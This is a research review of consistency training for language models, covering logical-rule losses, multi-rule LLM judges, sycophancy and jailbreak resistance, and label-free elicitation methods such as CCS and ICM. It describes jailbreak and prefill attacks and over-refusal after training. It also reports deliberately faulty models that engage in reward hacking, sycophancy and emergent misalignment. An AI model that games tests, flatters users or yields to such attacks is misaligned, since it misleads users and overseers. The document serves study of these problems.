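
They trained the model with a semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Let $a$ be the probability of "yes" to the first question and $b$ the probability of "yes" to the second. Three combinations of answers satisfy the rule: yes and yes, no and yes, and no and no. Adding their probabilities gives

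$$ab + (1-a)b + (1-a)(1-b) = 1 - a(1-b),$$

so the loss is $-\log(1 - a(1-b))$. If the model gives 0.9 to the first answer and 0.3 to the second, the loss is about 0.99. Raising $b$ to 0.9 reduces it to about 0.09. But lowering $a$ to 0.1 reduces it to about 0.07, so the model could satisfy the rule by denying that a daffodil is a flower.

To prevent this, Calanzone and colleagues added the known truth of the first fact to the rule. If a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable combination is yes and yes, and the loss becomes

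$$-\log(ab) = -\log a - \log b.$$

This is the ordinary loss for training on both facts, except that the rule supplies the second answer. The method therefore needs fewer labels than ordinary training, but still needs some, along with rules that somebody has checked.

They trained Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on facts about seven entities and tested it on 85 others. The share of implications its answers respected rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy suited to data with mostly false statements, rose from 0.81 to 0.96. Ordinary training on the same starting facts gave 0.72 for implications and an F1 score of 0.03, because about 90% of the statements were false and the model learned to call almost everything false.

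That comparison favors the semantic loss, because ordinary training included none of the conclusions. When both methods received 75% of all the training facts, including conclusions, each satisfied 98% of the implications, and ordinary training had a slightly better F1 score. The semantic loss helped mainly when there were few labels. With only 5% of the facts, it satisfied 92% of the implications, compared with 82% for ordinary training, and its F1 score was 0.81, compared with 0.72.

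The test showed that training carried over to facts about new entities, but the same 2,224 general implications, such as "birds can fly", applied to both the training and test entities. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that the model succeeded because the new entities resembled those in training.

### Training on implication broke negation

In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on one kind of rule and tested it on others. The negation rule requires opposite answers to a statement and its negation. The table shows how often the model's answers followed each rule, and the model's F1 score on facts.

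| Training | F1 on facts | Implication respected | Negation respected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Negation rule only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Implication rule only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Both rules | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

After training on implication alone, the model gave a statement and its negation the same answer 99% of the time. The implication loss did not involve negated statements, so it did not penalize the model for ignoring the word "not". Training on negation alone made the model worse at implication.

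The F1 score of 0.98 is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks. The test facts were conclusions the model had received no labels for, but the implication loss had probably trained it on many of the same questions, using answers derived from the rule. The Macaw experiment is better evidence because its test entities were new.

Training on both rules repaired most of the damage, although the model followed the implication rule less often than when it was trained on that rule alone. Calanzone and colleagues advise developers to train on the rules that matter for their application, or on all the rules together if they are unsure. This covers more rules but leaves open what happens with a rule nobody thought to include.

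The training did carry over to new subject matter. The Llama models trained on everyday facts were tested, without further training, on 302 trees of linked statements from another collection. Those trained on implication, or on both implication and negation, respected the implications in these trees more often than the original model did. Training on negation alone did not help and sometimes made the results worse.

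In a further test, they trained the model on facts about six broad categories, such as dogs and boats, and asked it about 432 narrower ones. The share of implications it respected rose from 0.63 to 0.80, and its score for negation rose from 0.26 to 0.42. Its score for reversed implications, such as "if a daffodil is not mortal, it is not a flower", fell from 0.84 to 0.59. But the formula printed for that score counts combinations of answers that don't break the rule, so the fall is hard to interpret.

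### Judges that overlook violations in a long list of rules

AI developers write long lists of rules for their models and often use another model to judge whether a response breaks any of them. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges reach the same verdict when given all the rules together as when given each rule alone. The tests used a simplified list of 57 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

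In one scenario, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and an AI system suggests a dose and recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57 rules.

Each verdict is yes, unsure or no, scored as 1, ½ or 0. For a ruleset $C$ with rules $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the verdict on scenario $s$ is consistent if

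$$Y_C(s) = \max_i Y_{c_i}(s),$$

where each $Y_{c_i}(s)$ comes from a separate question about one rule. A single broken rule should therefore be enough for a "yes" on the whole ruleset.

Judges were inconsistent in 10% to 30% of scenarios when given two rules, and in 40% to 80% when given all 57. The inconsistency arose because their verdicts on individual rules changed, nearly always towards leniency. When judges listed a verdict for every rule in the same response, their overall verdict almost always matched the list. Requiring them to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency in three of the six models tested but increased it in two.

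### Training the overall verdict to match the separate ones

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, with reinforcement learning. For each scenario, the model wrote its reasoning and an overall verdict $\hat{Y}_C(s)$. The main reward was

$$r(s, \hat{Y}_C) = \Pr\left[\hat{Y}_C(s) = \max_i Y^{(0)}_{c_i}(s)\right],$$

where $Y^{(0)}_{c_i}$ is the verdict on one rule from the model before training. No person supplied a correct verdict.

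The probability appears because a model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers sampled two answers per rule. If $p_i$ is the share of "yes" answers for rule $i$, the reward for an overall "yes" is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i).$$

If three rules each received one "yes" out of two and no other rule received any, an overall "yes" would earn 0.875.

The model could also have become consistent by changing its verdicts on the separate rules, so the researchers penalized it for departing from its original answers on those rules. They also gave smaller rewards for listing a verdict on every rule and for giving an overall verdict that matched the list.

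On 500 held-out scenarios, Gemma's inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. Only 3.7% of its separate verdicts changed, compared with 36.4% of its overall verdicts, and it still used all three answers. Its reasoning about the full ruleset grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200, and the researchers noticed it examining individual rules in more depth. They had earlier trained models to imitate consistent examples of reasoning, but those models tended to do poorly on held-out scenarios.

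Qwen3-8B also became much more consistent with the same method, but it came to answer "yes" almost every time. Training changed 81.6% of its overall verdicts. The reward helps explain how this can happen. A judge with a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation of any one rule would find at least one violation across 57 rules about 68% of the time, even if every response were acceptable. Always answering "yes" would then earn much of the reward without judging the scenario.

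This also shows why an overall verdict can agree with the separate verdicts and still be wrong. A judge that sees one rule at a time may apply "Be warm" or "Be concise and conversational" too strictly, and other rules may properly limit how a rule applies. Liao and colleagues accept that a developer could just as well train the separate verdicts to match the overall one. They also reduced Gemma's inconsistency without training it, by rewriting the rules to state which ones took priority. Two rewritten rulesets made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios consistent, while making 4.0% inconsistent, so unclear rules were part of the problem.

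### New marking criteria

Liao and colleagues tested new scenarios but used the same 57 rules throughout the training experiments, so they showed transfer only to new facts under the same rule. They don't report testing the trained judges on a new ruleset. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did change the criteria in a related experiment. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, they trained judges that mark a response against several criteria at once.

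Their method uses a copy of the judge that changes more slowly during training. The judge analyzes every criterion in one response, and the copy then reads each part of that response with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. A consistency loss penalizes differences between the two models' word probabilities, which trains the judge to analyze each criterion as though the others were absent.

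Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on criteria for answers to scientific questions, then tested it on two other collections without further training. On general instructions marked from 1 to 5, agreement between its joint and separate verdicts rose from 72.2% to 82.0%, slightly higher than the 80.3% from training on that collection directly. On medical conversations, agreement rose only from 87.4% to 89.0%, and the share of conversations with no disagreement stayed at 34%.

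The criteria and marking scales were new, so this is a harder test than new scenarios under a fixed ruleset. But the model still had to meet the same requirement, that its verdict on one criterion should not depend on which other criteria appear beside it.

Greater consistency did not always bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of an outside model. When Yu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-8B for the medical collection, agreement between its joint and separate verdicts rose from 81.9% to 87.4%. But agreement between its joint verdicts and those of GPT-4.1, their reference model, fell from 77.3% to 73.1%.

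### Comparing items in the prompt and recalling stored facts

These results differ from the reversal experiments because one change in how the model processes its input can help with every case. A simple calculation shows how this could work for contradiction. Suppose $f(P, H)$ is any score for how strongly P contradicts H, however unreliable. Averaging it over both orders gives

$$g(P, H) = \frac{f(P, H) + f(H, P)}{2},$$

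which always equals $g(H, P)$. A model that learned to compute something like $g$ would obey the symmetry rule on sentences it had never seen, because both sentences are in the prompt and it needs no stored fact about that pair.

A model has no similar shortcut for naming the director of "A Journey Through Time", because the question contains no clue that the answer is Daphne Barrington, and learning to reverse a fact about somebody else doesn't supply her name.

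The judges' task resembles the sentence pairs because the scenario and all the rules are in the prompt. A judge can learn to consider each rule separately and apply that procedure to any scenario. Gemma's longer reasoning fits this explanation. So do Yu and colleagues' measurements of attention, which determines how much each part of a text influences what the model writes next. After training, the average share of attention from each analysis to its own earlier words rose from 0.623 to 0.809, while the average share to each analysis of another criterion fell from 0.039 to 0.014. They measured this on only ten examples.

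Calanzone and colleagues' experiments fall between these cases. The model had to recall facts, but the facts were related. If training strengthens the connection between being a bird and being able to fly, it can improve answers about many birds. The invented celebrities had no such connections. This may be why the semantic loss worked on new entities, while training on thousands of reversed facts did not help with others.

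No experiment here changed only whether the answer was in the prompt while keeping the model, the rule and the consistency loss the same, so the explanation relies on comparing studies that differ in other ways. It does fit the earlier finding that models could reverse a fact in their prompt but not the same kind of fact learned through fine-tuning.

A model that has the facts in its prompt can use a general procedure, but it still has to carry that procedure out. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, gave models an invented map and asked about the relative positions of its points. GPT-4o made no errors when the prompt listed coordinates. When the prompt instead gave each point's position relative to the previous one, which was still enough to work out every position, about 72% of GPT-4o's answers were wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons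 before answering, made almost no errors in either version.

A model that applies the same procedure to every case can also repeat the same mistake in every case. Qwen3-8B's tendency to answer "yes" carried over to held-out scenarios, as did Gemma's more careful reading, and both reduced inconsistency. To tell them apart, Liao and colleagues had to measure how often each judge gave each answer as well as how often its verdicts agreed.

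## Training a model to answer the same way when the prompt tries to sway it

Language models often give up a correct answer because the user has suggested a wrong one. This habit, called sycophancy, breaks the rule that a question should get the same answer with or without the user's guess. Researchers have trained models to follow this rule and found that the trained models also resist some misleading cues that weren't in the training data. But the training can also make an already sycophantic model more sycophantic.

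### The clean answer as a target

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, give an example from GPT-3.5. Asked a multiple-choice question about oil spills, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the supply of nutrients, which supported option A. When the prompt hinted at option B, the model argued, without mentioning the hint, that oil can break down and add nutrients.

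Bias-augmented consistency training starts by recording the model's reasoning and answer for the plain question, called the clean prompt. The developer then adds a hint to make a wrapped prompt, and trains the model to give the recorded response to that. If $y_{\text{clean}}$ is the recorded response, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{wrapped}}).$$

Training doesn't require knowing whether the recorded answer is right. That answer also stays fixed as the target, so training moves the answer to the wrapped prompt towards the answer to the clean prompt, whereas a generic consistency loss could move either. Chua and colleagues pointed the hints at random options, including correct ones, so that the model would learn to ignore hints rather than avoid whatever the user suggested.

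### From one cue to eight others

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 using only the suggested-answer cue, then tested it on new sets of questions with that cue and eight others. They also trained a control model on its own answers to clean prompts. The table shows how much more often each model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and the order of options, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

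| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square marks right options in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
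| Examples in which good bets always win, then one that loses | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |

On the eight untrained cues, the average fell from 43% to 27%, while the control averaged 38%. This transfer to different rules is larger than most of the gains on untrained rules in forecasting, but it depended on variety in the training data. When Chua and colleagues used one wording of the suggestion instead of many, the average fell by only about 20% in relative terms, compared with 37% in the main experiment.

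The two weakest results suggest that the model had learned to disregard text that points to an answer, which is the form most of the cues take. One of these results is for the order of the options, which adds no text to disregard. The other is for an argument in favor of a wrong option. This does add text, but Chua and colleagues suspect that the model copies flawed steps from the argument instead of simply settling on the suggested answer.

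Training on suggested answers also didn't make the model's answers more consistent across paraphrases. Chua and colleagues asked each question in ten wordings and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when all ten agree. Entropy was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for the control.

Training a model directly for consistency across paraphrases does improve it. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question in several formats and trained it towards the majority answer, skipping questions without one. Across 11 datasets, agreement between formats rose by 11.6% on average, and F1 by 8.9%. The gains extended to formats left out of training. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations and F1 in 74.

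A model can also learn to ignore too much of the prompt. On tasks that required GPT-3.5 to repeat a user's mistakes, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% after Chua and colleagues' consistency training.

### Matching internal activations

Two prompts can lead to the same answer through different internal computations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to make the computations match as well. Their method compares the model's activations, meaning its internal states at each layer as it reads the prompt. For example, the clean prompt might ask for 2 + 2 and offer 4 and 5 as options, while the wrapped prompt first says that a math expert usually picks 5. The loss is

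$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\left\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}}) \right\|^2,$$

where $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the activation at word position $t$ and layer $\ell$, and $h_0$ comes from the model before training. The average covers only the text that both prompts share at the end, because training on every position made the model unstable.

A preliminary test showed that this could work. Irpan and colleagues copied activations from the clean prompt into a small Gemma model while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

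They then trained models on pairs with suggested answers, and separately on jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The table compares their method with Chua and colleagues' method, which matches outputs.

| Test | Before training | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B resists a wrong suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
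| Gemini 2.5 Flash resists a wrong suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash complies with a jailbreak | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash answers harmless requests that look harmful | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Matching outputs was far better at stopping jailbreaks, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals. The jailbreak test mixed familiar and new kinds of attack, so we can't tell from it how well the training transfers to new ones.

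The methods also changed the model in different ways. Training a smaller Gemma model to match its outputs on clean and wrapped prompts made it less sycophantic but moved its activations for the two prompts further apart. Similar answers are therefore poor evidence that the model processes the two prompts alike.

### Frustration has no clean counterpart

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, compared four places to enforce agreement: the model's outputs, the activations that Irpan and colleagues had used, the internal states of the MLP blocks (which transform each word's representation separately), and the attention patterns. When the prompt suggested an answer, matching attention patterns worked best, leaving about 2% of the original bias on average across five models.

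All three internal methods failed the frustration test. Gautam and colleagues had a user reject every answer from Gemma 3 27B for 20 turns, with neutral messages such as "I don't think that's right, try again". Another model scored the replies for distress. The table shows how often the final reply reached a high level of distress.

| Training | Everyday requests | Math puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.4% | 89.3% |
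| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 46.7% |
| Outputs matched | 0% | 0% |
| Activations matched | 89.6% | 86.7% |
| MLP states matched | 88.8% | 94.7% |
| Attention matched | 84.8% | 90.7% |

Ordinary instruction training also raised distress on everyday requests, so some of the increase there may come from fine-tuning in general. But on the puzzles, instruction training nearly halved distress, while the internal methods had little effect.

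Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the structure of the data. Without its hint, a sycophancy prompt lines up word for word with the clean prompt. But a frustrating conversation contains many replies and rejections that the original question lacks, so most of its activations have no clean counterpart to match. Output matching avoids the problem because it needs only a calm reply as its target.

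Prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, show the same limit more clearly. The model reads from left to right, so its activations on the prompt are identical with and without the attacker's words. A loss that compares these activations is therefore zero even when the attack works. The attacks caused extra harmful compliance of 52% and 36% in the two models tested, and output matching eliminated it in both.

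### Helpful and harmful transfer

Gautam and colleagues also tested whether training against one problem helped with others. Output matching on jailbreaks cut sycophancy to 42% of its original level and lowered the average frustration score on puzzles from 4.50 to 0.81 out of 10. But MLP matching on sycophancy raised the frustration score to 5.91.

Training transferred best between closely related cases. Biographical facts about a historical figure can lead a model to speak as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model to ignore such facts about Hitler. When they used output matching, the model also stopped adopting any of the 43 other identities they tested, from Stalin to Marie Curie. Training on Gandhi instead worked just as well.

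A change in format could reverse the benefit. After training to stay calm under rejection, the model gave safer answers when facts about notorious people came before a question, and its average score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100. When the same facts came after the question, the score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. Gautam and colleagues think the model had learned to cooperate under pressure, including with a request to play a role.

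It is unclear whether this calmness training makes the model more or less resistant to jailbreaks. The paper reports a change from 0.49 to 0.87, but one table labels these figures as successful attacks and another labels them as refusals.

### Models with a fault already built in

Chua and colleagues and Irpan and colleagues mostly started from models that behaved acceptably on clean prompts. Africa and Mani asked what happens when the model is already faulty. They made 108 such models from seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, giving each model one of four faults:

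- *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by writing code that only passes the known tests.
- *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behavior that appears after narrow training, in this case on risky financial advice.
- *Sycophancy* here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. The models acquired it from about 20 examples in which the user was right and the model agreed.
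- *Spurious correlations* are accidental patterns that a model relies on, such as rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".

They then applied seven consistency methods. Two were output matching and activation matching. The other five trained the faulty model on labels it generated itself: its most confident answer out of three, the answer a separate ranking model chose from those produced in different ways, only answers that agreed across formats, a revised draft, or an answer to which it had attached a score. The last three columns of the table show the average percentage-point change in how often the fault appeared, for models with up to 20 billion parameters.

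| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Self-generated labels | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The two matching methods may have achieved their large reductions partly by damaging the models, since a model that has lost much of its ability may also be worse at gaming a test. Models trained with output matching averaged 26% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where guessing gives 25%, and those trained with activation matching averaged 28%. Models trained on self-generated labels averaged about 52%.

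The small fall in emergent misalignment came mainly from borderline answers. Another model scored answers from 0 to 100 on how well they matched human values. The rate of harmful answers fell by 6.7 percentage points when Africa and Mani counted every answer scoring below 40 as harmful, but by only 1.6 points when they counted just those below 20.

Results also varied with the model. Self-generated labels raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but had almost no effect on the version already trained to be a helpful assistant. In the two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Each method was run only once on each large model, so these reversals need to be replicated.

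The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues' results. Africa and Mani reply that Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well, while their own models' answers to clean prompts often contained the fault. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean prompt in their example training pair doesn't include a user's answer for the model to agree with.

### When picking the best-scoring answer spreads a fault

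Some of these methods generate several answers and train on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani derived a condition for when this choice makes a fault more common. Let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{answer is faulty} \mid \text{score} = s).$$

Choosing the top answer raises the share of faulty labels if $\eta(s)$ rises with the score and lowers it if $\eta(s)$ falls.

Suppose half of a model's answers score high and half score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers are sycophantic, compared with 40% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is sycophantic 50% of the time. Now draw two answers and keep the better one. At least one scores high in three cases out of four, so the chance that the chosen answer is sycophantic is

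$$0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 = 0.55.$$

With four answers to choose from, it rises to about 59%. If the two rates were swapped, choosing from two answers would lower it to 45%. If they were equal, choosing would make no difference.

A developer could check this condition before training by measuring whether higher-scoring answers are more often faulty. But the check requires a way to recognize the fault in individual answers, and the condition describes the labels, not the model trained on them.

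### Training on the model's own answers

In most of Africa and Mani's experiments, the score was only weakly related to whether an answer had the fault. The share of faulty answers usually varied by less than 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest scores. Choosing the top-scoring answer therefore could not have changed the labels much, but training still changed the models.

Using one answer per prompt, instead of having the model choose from several, often worked as well or better. In one experiment, labels that the model had scored itself reduced reward hacking by 22.0% with one answer per prompt, but did not reduce it when the model chose from eight.

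Africa and Mani also ran a control in which they trained the model on its own answers, with no scoring, revision or comparison. The model gave one answer to each prompt, always taking the most likely next word. Reward hacking fell in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, about as often as with most of the consistency methods. Much of the benefit on these two faults therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text. Some methods added to that benefit. Letting the separate ranking model choose cut reward hacking by 27.7 points, compared with 7.1 for the control.

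Better labels did not necessarily help. When Africa and Mani replaced half of the labels in a reward hacking experiment with ones from a 70-billion-parameter model, the reduction in reward hacking shrank from 24.9% to 2.4%. They suggest that changing the kind of text the model trains on matters more than label quality, but they have not established the full cause.

Sycophancy was different in that the control lowered it by 0.7 points on average, while the five methods that generate labels raised it by about 4. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection contribute to the rise. Their evidence is limited, because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control in direct comparisons. Their own condition doesn't explain the rise either, since sycophantic answers were about equally common at every score. The largest increase, 7.8 points, came from revising a draft,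 which involves no choice between answers.

### A fault can be consistent too

Africa and Mani's broader explanation is that consistency training tends to remove inconsistent behavior and strengthen consistent behavior. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while the reward hacking models tried many different tricks. As a rough measure of this variation, Africa and Mani compared the labels that an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model produced for the same prompts. The difference was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. This fits the explanation, but it compares two models, not one model's answers across different prompts.

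If a model praises the user's mistake in response to every version of a prompt, comparing its answers won't reveal the problem, and training on them will reinforce the praise. Irpan and colleagues guarded against this in their jailbreak training by using only harmful requests that the model refused when they were asked plainly. A person or another model has to recognize good answers to the plain prompts, so the method reduces the need for outside judgment but doesn't remove it.

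## Label-free supervision built on a symmetry rule

Some methods use no outside judgment and take every label from agreement among the model's own answers. They can perform as well as training on correct labels, but a consistency rule can't determine which of two conflicting answers is true. That information must already be in the model, and these methods can fail when something other than truth also fits the rule.

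### Opposite answers to yes and no

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a sign of truth in a model's internal states. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), adds "Yes" and then "No" to the same question and records the model's state after each. It subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and likewise for "No", so that the two don't differ merely because of the last word. It then looks for a direction, or weighted sum of the numbers in a state, that converts the two states into probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ with a low value of

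$$(p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}} - 1)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second rules out answering 50% to everything.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) recount the main objection, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raised in 2023. Features other than truth also reverse between "Yes" and "No". For example, if the prompt includes a statement that Alice would answer "Yes", she agrees with the "Yes" version and disagrees with the "No" version. A direction that tracks Alice's opinion can therefore satisfy the formula perfectly, and Farquhar and colleagues showed that CCS sometimes finds such a direction instead of one that tracks truth.

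### Labels that predict each other

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a set of statements true or false and then trains the model on those labels. The labels must be consistent, and the model must also be able to predict each one easily from the others. In one task, each statement is a claim that one reply to a user is more helpful and harmless than another. The consistency rule is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A".

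For a set $D$ of statements $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{the other labeled statements}\big) - I(D),$$

where $I(D)$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$, usually between 20 and 50, sets the weight of predictability. The model computes each probability with the other labeled statements in its prompt as examples. Without $I(D)$, calling every statement true would score well, because every label would be easy to predict.

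With about 2,000 statements there are too many possible labelings to check, so ICM searches step by step:

1. It gives a few statements, typically eight, random labels.
2. It picks a statement, favoring those related to statements it has already labeled, and chooses the label the model finds likelier given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent ways of labeling the two statements and keeps the one with the highest score.
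4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$. The number $T$ shrinks during the search, so ICM becomes less willing to accept a lower score.

The search can revisit statements it has already labeled and correct the labels. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

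### Three replies and eight consistent labelings

An invented example shows how little the rule settles. A user asks for help with a broken program. Reply A is short and fixes it, reply B is longer and fixes part of it, and reply C is the longest and fixes nothing. Six statements compare these replies, two for each pair, so there are 64 ways to label them. If exactly one statement in each pair must be true, eight remain, including these three:

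| Labeling | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more useful reply wins | A | B | A |
| The longer reply wins | B | C | C |
| The winners form a circle | A | B | C |

The length labeling satisfies the rule but gets every comparison wrong. The circular labeling also satisfies it, although no ranking could produce those labels. The rule can't rule this out because it only relates the two statements about the same pair.

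Predictability has to decide among the eight. Suppose the model predicts each label with probability 0.8 when the labels follow usefulness, and 0.9 when they follow length, which is easier to see. With $\alpha = 50$, the scores are

$$50 \times 6 \log 0.8 \approx -67 \quad \text{and} \quad 50 \times 6 \log 0.9 \approx -32,$$

so ICM would prefer the length labeling. The word "better" in the statements should push the model towards usefulness, but that comes from the model's understanding of the word, not from the rule.

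### As good as correct labels, on some tasks

Wen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models that had only been pretrained on text. The table compares ICM with CCS and with training on external labels. These labels were correct answers, except for the replies, where each was one person's judgment.

| Task | Outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this math solution correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
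| Is this answer true or a misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

Wen and colleagues chose the blog task because models do it much better than people. Five hired annotators were right about 60% of the time, although their labels never broke the symmetry rule. ICM's labels were also consistent, so its 20-point advantage came from what the model had learned about the writing.

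Another task was designed to be impossible. In each pair of poems, exactly one contained the word "sun", and that poem counted as better. The model was asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can't find a preference that the model doesn't already connect with the question, however consistent its labels are.

ICM also worked at a larger scale. Wen and colleagues used it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a version of Claude 4 Sonnet on those labels to score replies, and used the scores to train an assistant. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on math and code, where the human labels were probably better.

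### Removing the rule

Wen and colleagues tested ICM without its consistency rule. Accuracy fell only moderately on the misconceptions task, but on the replies, ICM almost always ended up giving every statement the same label. They concluded that predictability accounts for most of ICM's performance and that the rule mainly prevents this collapse.

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues later gave the rule a larger role in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, which rebuilt parts of ICM without directly optimizing predictability. The most useful parts were enforcing the rule and bootstrapping (using the model's answers from one round as examples in the next). Together they closed 83% to 100% of the accuracy gap between the model with no examples and the model with many correctly labeled ones. Examples with random labels alone closed 53% to 93%, since even wrong examples show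 the model what the task is.

For the math solutions and the replies, fine-tuning the model on its first answers, once they were made consistent, worked nearly as well as fine-tuning it on correct labels. In comments on the announcement post, *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, a researcher who had mentored follow-up work also came to doubt that predictability was essential, and someone replicating the method found that consistency mattered much more than predictability.

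The rule can improve labels without containing any information about which reply is better. Suppose a model tends to answer "true" and gives "A is better than B" a probability of 0.8 and "B is better than A" a probability of 0.6. Labeled separately, both statements would be marked true, so one label must be wrong. Enforcing the rule labels the more probable statement true and the other false. If A is better, both labels are now right. Comparing the two probabilities cancels the model's tendency to answer "true" and uses a preference that was already in its answers. But if B is better and the model prefers A only because it is longer, enforcing the rule makes the labels consistent but both wrong.

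For the misconceptions task, however, Shrivastava and colleagues found that the rule relied on the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to share a label whenever their correct labels matched. One question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and four of the wrong answers are London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forced ICM to label all four true or all four false, so a model that could reject one of them got the others right too. ICM's 90.9% on this task is therefore not a clean test of label-free supervision.

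ICM has also been hard to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on the replies, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 statements. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. They would have needed correct labels to detect the peak and stop there.

The simpler methods had limits too. When the training sets grew from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, but the label-free methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near-chance accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that large training runs teach the model something new, while label-free methods only bring out what it has already learned.

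### Three conditions that ordinary tests leave out

Most of these tests used datasets that suited label-free methods. Truth was the most obvious difference between examples, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer. Canavan and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Shrivastava's, built datasets without these advantages and used them to test CCS, bootstrapping and several related methods. They didn't test ICM, but bootstrapping had produced similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

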